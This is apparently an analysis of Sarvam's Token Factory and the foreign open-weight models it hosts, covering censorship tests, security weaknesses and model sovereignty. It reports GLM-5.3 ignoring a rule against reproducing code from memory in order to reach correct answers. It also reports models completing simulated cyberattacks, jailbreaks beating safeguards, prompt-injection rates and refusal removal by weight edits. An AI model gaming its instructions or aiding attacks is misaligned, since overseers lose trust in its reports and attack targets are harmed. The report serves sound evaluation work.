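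**If GPU sales stopped**, Sarvam would keep the chips it has and slowly lose them to breakdowns. Meta's account of training Llama 3 in 2024 gives a rough idea of the rate. On 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs or GPU memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every such fault destroyed a chip, Sarvam would lose about 9% of its chips a year and have about 75% left after three years. The real loss would probably be smaller, since many chips recover after a restart and Sarvam may have spares.

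Growing demand would cause more trouble than GPU breakdowns. If demand doubled every year, after three years Sarvam would face eight times today's demand with perhaps three-quarters of today's GPUs, enough to meet less than a tenth of that demand. More efficient software and smaller models would close part of the gap, but Sarvam would still have to ration access. The largest models would be the obvious ones to drop, because smaller models could serve many more people with the same chips. K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H100s, and K3.1 Pro may well need as much.

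Buying GPUs elsewhere would be difficult. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, is also American, and the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips risk breaking its export rules. A halt in GPU supplies would also slow the training of Indian models, so it is the one disruption that an indigenous model would offer little protection against.

### Sarvam can cut customers off too

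Sarvam is the company with the most immediate power over a Token Factory customer. It can raise prices, drop a model that few people use, or run out of money. Its introductory prices expire at the end of December, so some customers will face a price change within weeks.

Open weights also offer some protection, because a customer can move to another Indian host, such as E2E Networks or IndieRouter. The move requires few software changes if the new host also accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Other hosts can run even Sarvam 105B, because Sarvam published its weights. A hospital or bank can test its fallback by checking a second Indian host's privacy terms, opening an account and then sending it a day's real traffic.

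## Test how the foreign models behave

A customer who moves from Sarvam to another Indian host of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gets much the same answers, because both hosts run the same weights. Training determines most of a model's behaviour, including which questions it avoids, how it describes a border dispute and how easily a hidden instruction misleads it. A host gets all of this behaviour with the weights, but not the software that the developer runs around the model on its own servers.

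### What stays behind in DeepSeek's app

In early 2025, Indian journalists asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Arunachal Pradesh, a state on India's Himalayan border that China claims. In Asianet Newsable's *'Beyond my current scope'*, reporters asked where the state is, and the app replied that this was beyond its scope and suggested another subject. It gave the same reply when they asked for the home state of Kiren Rijiju, a minister from Arunachal Pradesh. A member told India's Parliament that the app readily confirmed Uttar Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh as parts of India but refused to confirm Arunachal Pradesh.

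NDTV's *1962 Indo-Sino War, Arunachal Pradesh* reports that the chatbot began to answer a question about "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks at Tiananmen Square in 1989, before an error message replaced the text. The model had started to answer, so separate software must have removed its reply. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor prompts and replies and overwrite sensitive ones. An Indian host that downloads only the weights doesn't get these filters.

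Filters don't explain all of the censorship, though. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the censorship in R1, DeepSeek's early 2025 model, persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on R1's answers. Those smaller models can run without DeepSeek's servers, so R1 must have learned at least part of the behaviour in training.

Sarvam doesn't offer R1, and the results for it are now dated. But the distinction matters for newer tests, because a test run through a developer's own service may include refusals that a copy in India would not produce.

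### Political answers from the models nearest to Sarvam's

The closest published test to Sarvam's catalogue is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026), which asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting various claims. Some claims came from current Russian, Chinese and Iranian state propaganda. For comparison, the test also included 50 harmless facts, such as Finland joining NATO, and 50 well-documented claims that embarrass China, such as the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. Each model received each claim in four wordings, from a plain request to one that cast the model as a news influencer. A separate AI model judged whether each post kept the claim intact or made it stronger, and agreed with human readers about 92% of the time.

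| Model tested | Version Sarvam serves | Promoted harmless claims | Promoted claims critical of China | Promoted state propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash | 96% | 18% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | 96% | 41% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro | 88% | 24% | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 5.3 | 99% | 92% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Same | 97% | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not offered | 95% | 77% | 44% |
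| Claude Opus 5 | Not offered | 70% | 83% | 13% |

The two DeepSeek models and Kimi K3 wrote far fewer posts when the facts embarrassed China. GLM 5.2 dropped by only 7 points, compared with 18 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a buyer can't predict how a model will handle these subjects just from knowing that it is Chinese.

Quelle and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, and could not separate the effects of filters from trained behaviour. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. If K3 had written all 55 posts, its score would have risen from 24% to about 52%, still 36 points below its score on harmless claims. By this rough estimate, the block accounts for at most about half of the gap. There is no similar estimate for DeepSeek, and Sarvam's copy of V4 Pro might score higher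 than 41%. Once Sarvam has enabled the model for their account, any Token Factory user could check by running the same 50 claims through it.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment on whether models help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. The researchers wrote 72 requests, each with one version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Only the place names and the word for the government changed. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in the foreign democracy and 29% of those set in the invented place. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

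The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. They refused 54% of pro-government requests that involved organising, compared with 24% of those that only expressed an opinion.

Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the developers' platforms as refusals, so a copy hosted in India might refuse less. They also tested two small open-weight models, an old Qwen and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Together these refused 37% of the requests about China and 22% of those about the foreign democracy, a much smaller gap. That may mean the developers' own services add much of the censorship, but two small models, one of them American, aren't enough to establish it.

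Refusals are also the easiest form of political bias to notice. In the same experiment, about 2% of the Chinese models' political answers in English and 23% of those in Chinese were evasive, for example sending the user to official channels instead of helping. A tester who counted only refusals would have recorded those answers as help.

Some models answer fully but repeat the official line. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read 128 answers in Chinese, 32 from each of four models, to questions sensitive for the Communist Party. They found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's, but none in GLM's, of which 88% were accurate and the rest were refusals. The study used earlier versions of these models. There is less direct evidence about Qwen 3.8 27B, the version Sarvam serves, than about any other Chinese model in the catalogue, and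 the older results are a good reason to test it.

The language of the question can matter as much as the model. In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The rates in Hindi and Tamil may be closer to the English rate than to the Chinese one, but that is a guess.

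### Questions about India

None of the 2026 tests above used an Indian language, and none of their published results separate out Indian subjects. The newspaper tests about Arunachal Pradesh used an app that Sarvam doesn't use and a model it doesn't serve. R1's weights might give a very different answer. In early 2025 an Indian politician posted a screenshot of an R1 response describing Arunachal Pradesh as "an integral and inalienable part" of India. This is weak evidence, because the screenshot didn't show who was hosting the model or what the user had typed earlier.

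*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) offers a good design for an Indian test. It asked language models about the same territorial disputes, including Kashmir, in different languages and found that the answers changed with the language. A tester could ask about Arunachal Pradesh, Aksai Chin and Kashmir in English, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, and check whether the answers contradict one another. If a model assigns a district to India in Hindi and to China in Chinese, its answers match the claims of each user's own government.

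The tester also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. China controls Aksai Chin and India claims it, so a good answer includes both facts. But Indian law makes it an offence to publish a map of India that differs from the official one, which shows Aksai Chin as Indian. A government department may therefore want an answer that follows the official position, while a newspaper or a university wants the full account. An Indian host could tune a model either way, so control over a model's behaviour lets a country add its own propaganda as well as correct foreign propaganda.

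How the models behave in Indian languages is a safety concern as well as a political one. Quelle and colleagues note that safety features usually work less well outside English, especially in languages with little training data. For the hospital in Maharashtra, a model that reliably declines to guess a dose in English but guesses in Marathi would be far more dangerous than one that avoids discussing Tiananmen.

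### Security weaknesses

Models also differ in how easily prompt injection misleads them. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

That finding is more than a year old, and at least one other Chinese developer has done better since. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers, much as Sarvam does. They tried 31 publicly known attacks that plant instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist attacks designed specifically for it for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American models.

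Sarvam now serves GLM-5.3, which has a different weakness. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the AI security company Irregular. Its researchers asked the model to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code and told it not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory anyway and used it to reach the right answer. A bank that tells an agent never to change a customer's record without approval needs to know how often the agent ignores such rules, which a score based only on correct answers would not show.

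GLM-5.3 is also unusually willing to help with hacking. It refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in tests at Anthropic. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers at CAISI had already found a similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the ten tasks they gave it that involved building working attacks.

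Hosting GLM-5.3 in India probably adds little to the danger from serious criminals, who can download the weights themselves. But it does make the model easier for people without GPUs to use, and therefore to misuse. Sarvam can reduce that risk by watching for abuse and closing accounts, which isn't possible when someone runs a private copy.

In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested R1's weights outside DeepSeek's service. It gave the model 50 programming tasks with and without added details about the customer, using more than 30,000 prompts in all. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. When the customer was connected to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time, sometimes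 after planning a full answer.

CrowdStrike's researchers suggested that training DeepSeek's model to react negatively to certain subjects might have made it perform worse on unrelated tasks that mention them. They didn't conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone. No published test appears to have repeated the experiment on V4.1 Flash. An Indian software firm could do so cheaply, with prompts that mention a customer in Arunachal Pradesh or the Tibetan settlement in Dharamshala.

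Testing can also miss a fault, because a model might behave badly only in rare circumstances that no tester thinks to try. Examining the model's weights doesn't reliably reveal such faults either. This problem applies to every developer's models.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi

Kimi K3 raised much the same worry as GLM. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

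Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Leaving material out of training protects an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse. Someone who holds the weights can remove a refusal with a fairly small edit, but has to train the model further to supply knowledge it never acquired. But the same knowledge also helps defenders. The security team at the Chennai bank might want the strongest model to attack the bank's own systems and find the holes before criminals do. It gets the 81% version instead, whether or not anyone in India would have chosen to leave the material out.

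Indian users lose little in this case, and many of them would probably approve. But developers make thousands of such decisions without announcing them, such as how much Marathi to include, which history books to use and whose medical guidelines to prefer. A host without the training data can measure the effects only by testing the model.

### What a host can change

The quickest remedy is to add a standing instruction to every request, such as one to describe disputed borders by stating who controls and who claims each area. A host can also filter the model's inputs or outputs. Filters work well for blocking attack code or a dangerous dose, but they are much less useful against a one-sided account of history because they can only remove the answer, not improve it.

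CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a self-hosted copy would run, and compared it with American models that had their filters switched on. The comparison is fair for a buyer whose host adds no filters, but a host that installed good ones could close part of the gap.

Retraining changes a model's behavior more deeply. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects censored in China. It reported that the new version, R1 1776, answered questions on those subjects without censorship and performed about as well as the original on reasoning tests. Two months later, Microsoft released its own version of R1 and said it answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked subjects.

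Compressing a model can partly undo such a repair. Hosts often compress models by storing the weights with fewer digits of precision, which saves memory. In 2025, Can Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 was free of the old censorship at full precision, but when they compressed it, some refusals in line with Communist Party positions came back. A buyer therefore needs test results for the exact file that the host runs, not just for the original.

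Some developers edit a model's weights directly to remove the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tried this on censored Chinese models, followed by light fine-tuning to repair any damage. It also tried training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects. Removing refusals helps only when the model knows the answer and withholds it. It would do little for the older Qwen models that *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* examined, because they rarely refused and gave the official line instead.

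*From Latents to Wires* (2026) warns that the same edit can also remove refusals that a host wants to keep. Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on harmless everyday instructions, and the share of dangerous requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. An Indian company that trained GLM on Marathi conversations could make it more useful to the hospital but less safe.

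Further fine-tuning can also weaken a correction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built corrections into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned the models for other purposes. The edits survived almost intact but lost much of their effect on behaviour. If Sarvam corrected a model and a bank then trained it further on customer complaints, the bank would have to check the correction again. Sarvam would also have to repeat the correction for each new release from DeepSeek.

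People in India can therefore correct these models, which they couldn't do with a closed American one. But a Token Factory customer who only uses Sarvam's API can't retrain Sarvam's copy. The customer can add instructions and filters, ask Sarvam to change the model, or download the weights and pay to run a corrected version.

### American and Indian models need the same tests

Of the models Sarvam offers, Google's Gemma did worst in the propaganda test, promoting 78% of the claims. Kimi K3 promoted 25%, fewer than any of OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, promoting only 13%, but it also failed to produce a faithful post for 30% of the harmless facts.

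American models can also pick up a political slant by accident. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3 12B on data that looked harmless enough to pass moderation, and found that this data could steer the models' ideology.

In February 2024, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, said that an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist broke Indian rules. The government could complain and threaten, but only Google could change the model. With a Gemma model whose weights Sarvam holds, an Indian company could make the change itself, though a minister's objection may not be a good reason to do so.

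None of the evaluations above included Sarvam 105B. Its developer knows what went into the training data and can retrain the model without waiting for anyone abroad, which is an advantage when something goes wrong, but this doesn't show that the model is less biased or harder to hijack than GLM. An Indian developer may also be more exposed to pressure from Indian politicians, so a newspaper should test Sarvam 105B on criticism of the Indian government as carefully as it tests DeepSeek on criticism of the Chinese government.

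### A test plan for a buyer

Small tests can be badly misleading. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* measured how much more often models refused questions sensitive in China than comparable questions that weren't. When the test grew from eight questions to 32, the gap fell from 88 percentage points to 9 for Kimi K2, and from 75 to slightly below zero for DeepSeek V3.

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Eight passes are therefore consistent with a failure rate above 30%, while 300 passes suggest a rate below about 1%, provided the test questions resemble real use.

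For the Chennai bank, a reasonable plan would be:

1. **Fix the version.** Record the model's name and date, the precision of its weights, and any instructions or filters Sarvam adds. Ask for notice before any of these change.
2. **Write 300 prompts from real work**, with names and account numbers replaced, and translate them into Tamil. Decide in advance which errors are unacceptable and how many of the others the bank will tolerate.
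3. **Add matched pairs.** Keep the request the same and change only the place, for example from Kerala to Arunachal Pradesh or Tibet. Do this for programming tasks as well, and run the code through a security scanner.
4. **Attack the whole system.** Hide instructions in complaints and attachments, and check whether the model obeys them or breaks the bank's own rules.
5. **Compare several models** through the same service, including Sarvam 105B and Gemma. Have fluent readers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and count evasions separately from refusals.
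6. **Correct the faults and run everything again**, including the ordinary tasks, to catch any damage from the correction. Repeat the tests after each new version.

The computing costs very little. Running 300 prompts five times each in two languages makes 3,000 requests. V4.1 Flash would cost about ₹125 at Sarvam's introductory prices, assuming 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per request. Reading the answers at a minute each would take about 50 hours, so the bank should budget mainly for readers who know both Tamil and banking.

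## Check what makes a model Indian

Critics who say only indigenous models make a country sovereign need a way to identify them, but India has no agreed test. In February 2026, PIB wrote that homegrown models must train on "Indian languages, local data, and real-world contexts". A foreign model that an Indian company fine-tuned on Hindi and Tamil text could meet that description. Requiring training from scratch is stricter, but it covers only the weights. The data, design, software, chips and staff can still come from abroad.

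### The parts of Sarvam 105B

Sarvam 105B is the only text model in Token Factory's catalogue that could be called indigenous. Sarvam trained it entirely in India, from random starting weights, on about 12 trillion tokens of text and code. The table draws on the company's technical post and Nvidia's accounts of the work.

| Part | Where it came from | Could someone abroad take it back? |
|---|---|---|
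| Weights | Sarvam trained them in India | No |
| Data | Sarvam collected, filtered and generated it, and added some of Nvidia's open datasets | No, Sarvam can keep copies |
| Tokeniser | Sarvam built its own | No |
| Architecture | Sarvam combined published methods, several of them Chinese | No |
| Training software | Nvidia's NeMo and Megatron-LM, plus Sarvam's own code | Not the published code, but Nvidia could stop improving it |
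| Chips | More than 4,000 Nvidia H100s in India | Not the existing ones, but future sales could stop |
| Staff | Sarvam's team, with help from Nvidia engineers | Nvidia's help could end |
| Ownership | The founders, Indian and American investors, and possibly a small government stake | A foreign buyer could acquire the company if Indian rules allowed it, but not recall the published weights |

The model uses only about 10 billion of its 105 billion weights for each token. In 31 of its 32 layers, most of the weights are in 128 small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only the eight with the highest scores, plus a shared expert that processes every token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a lot of knowledge without making each answer slow and expensive.

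Sarvam's method of handling long texts, multi-head latent attention, comes from DeepSeek, which introduced it in 2024. As the engine reads a prompt, it stores results for each token, and the results for a long contract can fill a GPU's memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's results into a much shorter list of numbers. NVIDIA describes Sarvam's version as "similar to DeepSeek-V3".

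The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, also used Chinese research. In this stage, the model attempts problems and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sarvam used a version of GRPO, a method from DeepSeek, with changes inspired by a method from MiniMax, another Chinese company.

Borrowing a published method is different from running someone else's model, though a critic who objects to Chinese weights might object to both. DeepSeek can't withdraw the method, and none of DeepSeek's trained behaviour comes with it. DeepSeek also borrowed a published method when it built its own models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

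Nvidia's part is harder to dismiss. Nvidia says Sarvam used Nvidia software to prepare the multilingual data, train the models and run the reinforcement learning, and that its own engineers "helped Sarvam AI build" the models. Sarvam says it developed and ran every stage of the training pipeline in-house, though it credits Nvidia with contributing libraries used throughout. Both companies have a reason to stress their own role. Nvidia's most detailed account is about making Sarvam's smaller 30B model run faster, which suggests that its engineers did more for the serving software than for the model itself. Still, "in-house" is too strong a description of a pipeline built on Nvidia's tools.

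Sarvam 105B may also have learned partly from foreign models' answers, even though it never contained their weights. Sarvam used a subset of Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, and many datasets in that collection contain text written by other models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Neither Sarvam nor Nvidia has said which ones Sarvam chose. Sarvam also based its safety training on an internal specification, which drew on the published "constitutions" of leading developers and added risks specific to India.

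CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reported another concern, that a model may not be sovereign once its weights are public. Publishing the weights does give up exclusivity, since a company in Shanghai can now run Sarvam 105B. But it takes nothing away from Indian users and gives them some protection if Sarvam fails or a foreign company buys it.

### The models Sarvam adapted

Before training its large models, Sarvam adapted smaller foreign ones. It built its translation model, Sarvam-Translate, from a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* explains that Gemma split Indian-language text into fewer tokens than the other open models Sarvam considered, which made training and use cheaper. Gemma also understood several Indian languages already.

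Sarvam fine-tuned the model in two stages. It first used a large and varied set of translations to widen the range of languages, then a smaller, carefully chosen set to teach the model to preserve formatting, such as the equations in a scientific paper or the code in a program. The resulting model handles paragraphs in all 22 of India's official languages and long documents in 15 of them.

That was a sensible way to build a translator, but it came with a foreign licence. Google reserved the right to restrict the use of Gemma 3, and the same terms cover models derived from it, such as Sarvam-Translate. Someone who wants no foreign company to have a say over a public service therefore has more reason to worry about Sarvam-Translate than about the MIT-licensed DeepSeek weights in Token Factory.

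Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, drew much more criticism. NVIDIA (2025) lists its base as Mistral Small 3.1, from the French developer Mistral. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the launch embarrassing. He pointed out that India's best-known AI startup had released a fine-tuned Mistral model. He added that the model had only 23 downloads after two days, while one made by two Korean students had about 200,000 in a month.

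Two days of downloads are a poor measure of a model's quality. The complaint about Sarvam-M's origin was more significant, because IndiaAI had chosen Sarvam to build a foundation model only a month earlier, and many people mistook Sarvam-M, a separate project, for the first result of that work. The following March, Sarvam released the models it had trained from scratch.

### What a team learns by starting from nothing

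Fine-tuning is a difficult way to improve a model's tokeniser, because the model's weights were trained to work with particular tokens. Sarvam wanted to improve Gemma's tokeniser, which, according to Google DeepMind, handled Manipuri, Santali and Kashmiri badly. When Sarvam trained its own models, it could design the tokeniser first, and it reports that the new one is much more efficient for Manipuri and Santali.

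A team that trains a model from scratch also has to choose the training data. Sarvam tried different mixtures of code, mathematics, web pages and Indian-language text, and gave much of the multilingual share to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. If the model produces poor Marathi, its developers can examine the Marathi text they trained it on. A company that fine-tunes DeepSeek can add better Marathi text but can't find out what went wrong in the original training.

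Engineers learn skills from long training runs that they don't learn from hosting. NVIDIA reports that Sarvam's early GPU clusters were unreliable during month-long runs, and that chips were underused while other machines prepared messy text in mixed Hindi and English. The engineers also had to stop the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others badly trained. Engineers who download a trained model don't face that problem because its experts already work.

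A rough calculation suggests that most of Sarvam's GPU time went on something other than the main training runs. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.7 million GPU-hours, using a chip similar to the H100. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of active weights times the number of tokens. At DeepSeek's efficiency, Sarvam 105B would have needed about 600,000 GPU-hours and Sarvam 30B under 200,000. Together that is less than 5% of the 17.7 million GPU-hours in Sarvam's six-month allocation. Even if Sarvam was only a quarter as efficient, more than 80% of the time was left for other uses. These would include experiments, failed runs, generating data, reinforcement learning, other models and idle chips, though there is no public breakdown. A team probably learns more from the experiments than from watching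 the final run.

Fine-tuning and hosting models teach a company useful skills, but not how to produce a capable base model. Sarvam and Nvidia doubled the speed of the 30B model on H100s by rewriting the code that runs it, and that experience presumably helps Token Factory serve DeepSeek cheaply. A company that adapts models also learns to collect examples, run reinforcement learning and test the results.

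### South Korea's line

South Korea has had to turn this distinction into a rule. In August 2025, its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to develop sovereign foundation models with public support, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. In the first results, announced on 15 January 2026, the ministry dropped NC AI because of its scores. It also dropped Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest search company, which had scored well enough to continue, because its model wasn't independent.

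Naver had used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers the language part of the model can use. In outside comparisons, Naver's encoder weights were more than 99% similar to Qwen's. Naver acknowledged using the encoder and defended it as an engineering choice that kept the model compatible with other systems. It said the core of the model was its own.

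The ministry allowed teams to use open-source technology but required them to reset the weights and do the training themselves. It treated this as a basic condition for calling a model independent, because a team that keeps someone else's trained weights has not done the whole process of making a model. Naver's language model did not compensate for the borrowed encoder.

The rule is strict, but outsiders can check it. Shortly before the results, the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage, one of the five teams, of copying Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, after which the accuser apologised and Upstage stayed in the contest.

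Such records help because a model with random weights starts by guessing. Developers usually measure its error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, guessing gives the correct one a probability of about 1 in 250,000, so the error starts at about 12.4, then falls. A model built on copied weights would normally start much lower. Someone could fake a graph, so copies of the weights saved at intervals during training are better evidence.

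If Sarvam's account is accurate, Sarvam 105B would pass the Korean test. It doesn't process images, so it has no borrowed vision encoder, and the DeepSeek attention method it uses would count as open technology. Upstage showed its training records publicly, but Sarvam doesn't appear to have done so. Sarvam-M and Sarvam-Translate would both fail the test.

Korea would also have rejected at least one project that the Indian government counts as indigenous. Gnani, a speech company chosen under the IndiaAI Mission, is building a 14-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's Nemotron Speech models, according to NVIDIA's account of its work in India. IndiaAI said from the start that it would consider adapted models if the experts approved, so Gnani has broken no rule. But a model that an Indian official calls "indigenous" may still be built on a foreign one.

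Korea's rule suits a contest to find out who can build models, but it would make much less sense as a rule for buyers. Naver's borrowed encoder could run on a disconnected Korean server without Alibaba seeing any of the images, so a Seoul hospital that wanted privacy would gain nothing from the ministry's decision.

Future models may be harder to classify. Business Today's *Nvidia ropes in Sarvam, Mistral, Perplexity in global 'Nemotron Coalition'* (2026) reported that Sarvam would pool data, computing power and expertise with other labs to develop open models. If Sarvam supplies the Indian-language data for a model that Nvidia trains in the United States, the Korean test would classify it clearly but the Indian test would not.

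### Singapore's choice

AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch. It released them in 2023, with three and seven billion parameters. It built later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma instead, and in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

For that version, the developers continued training Qwen on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, under 1% of what Sarvam 105B needed. Singapore could therefore focus on languages such as Burmese and Malay and leave the expensive general training to Alibaba.

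The drawbacks are that SEA-LION inherits whatever Alibaba trained into Qwen, and its developers have to adapt and test each new base model. But AI Singapore has changed suppliers several times, so it isn't tied to Alibaba. For a small country, building on foreign models may be a better use of money than training a weaker model of its own.

India is large enough to both adapt existing models, as Singapore does, and train its own from scratch. Its languages have far more speakers than Singapore has people, and its AI programme is much bigger. Adapting a model would give a ministry a good Marathi assistant sooner, while a few teams such as Sarvam and BharatGen keep the ability to train from scratch. A rule that counts only models trained from scratch as Indian would exclude the adapted models, which are cheaper to build.

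### How Sarvam 105B compares with the models beside it

The best independent comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work into one index. On 2 April, it gave Sarvam 105B a score of 18 (Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). Later that month, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Token Factory serves, a score of 52 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The dates suggest that both scores come from the same version of the index.

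| Model | Developer's country | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | India, on a French base | 8 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 54 |

V4 Pro has about 15 times as many weights as Sarvam 105B, so it's not surprising that it's better. But size doesn't explain the whole gap, because GLM-4.5-Air, Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss-120B are about the same size as Sarvam 105B and all scored higher. The number of weights used per token doesn't explain it either, because gpt-oss-120B, the highest scorer of the three, uses about half as many as Sarvam 105B.

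Sarvam's own results look much better. In the company's technical post, Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on most tests, including a difficult science exam (78.7% against 75.0%). Many of those tests are mathematics and knowledge exams on which several of the models score above 80%. Artificial Analysis included harder practical work, such as solving problems through a computer's command line, where Sarvam 105B scored 1.5%, GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%, and the leading open-weight models between 43% and 46%. In the same independent evaluation, however, Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on a group of tests in which a model carries out tasks over many steps.

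Its tendency to make things up is more worrying. Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test, scored from −100 to 100, that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines. Sarvam 105B scored −60, compared with −10 for V4 Pro and +6 for Kimi K2.6. If it had attempted every question, −60 would mean 20% right and 80% wrong. The questions are deliberately obscure, so everyday use would produce far fewer errors, but the result means that Sarvam 105B often answers when it should decline.

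More recent scores are hard to compare with Sarvam's 18 because the index has changed. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave an updated DeepSeek V4 Flash a score of 50, six points above V4 Pro, which puts V4 Pro at 44, eight points below its April score. The updated V4 Flash scored ten points more than the April version with the same architecture, so the whole improvement came from better training. *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights per token, only slightly more than Sarvam 105B uses. A better Indian model with roughly the same running cost therefore looks possible.

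The gap can also be measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. To show that its own model could compete with larger ones, Sarvam compared it with models from the spring of 2025, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1-0528, and got mixed results. Those models are now about a year and a half old.

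### The Indian-language advantage

Sarvam 105B should do best in Indian languages, and its developer, Sarvam, reports that it does. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts on everyday subjects, science, mathematics and coding into 22 Indian languages. It wrote each translation in both the language's own script and the Roman letters that many people use in messages, for 4,840 prompts in total. It used Google's Gemini 3 to compare pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of the comparisons overall, and 84% of those on science, mathematics and coding.

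That lead is impressively large, and including Roman letters was a good idea. But Sarvam designed the test for its own model, and Gemini's judgement of Santali or Bodo may not match a native speaker's. The prompts were also translated from English, so they test Indian languages better than knowledge of Indian life. A translated physics problem, for example, doesn't test whether a model can explain how to arrange a ration card.

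The results also date from March, before DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot released the versions that Token Factory now sells. There appears to be no published independent comparison of Sarvam 105B with those versions in Indian languages. Sarvam could run a comparison cheaply, because it already hosts all the models.

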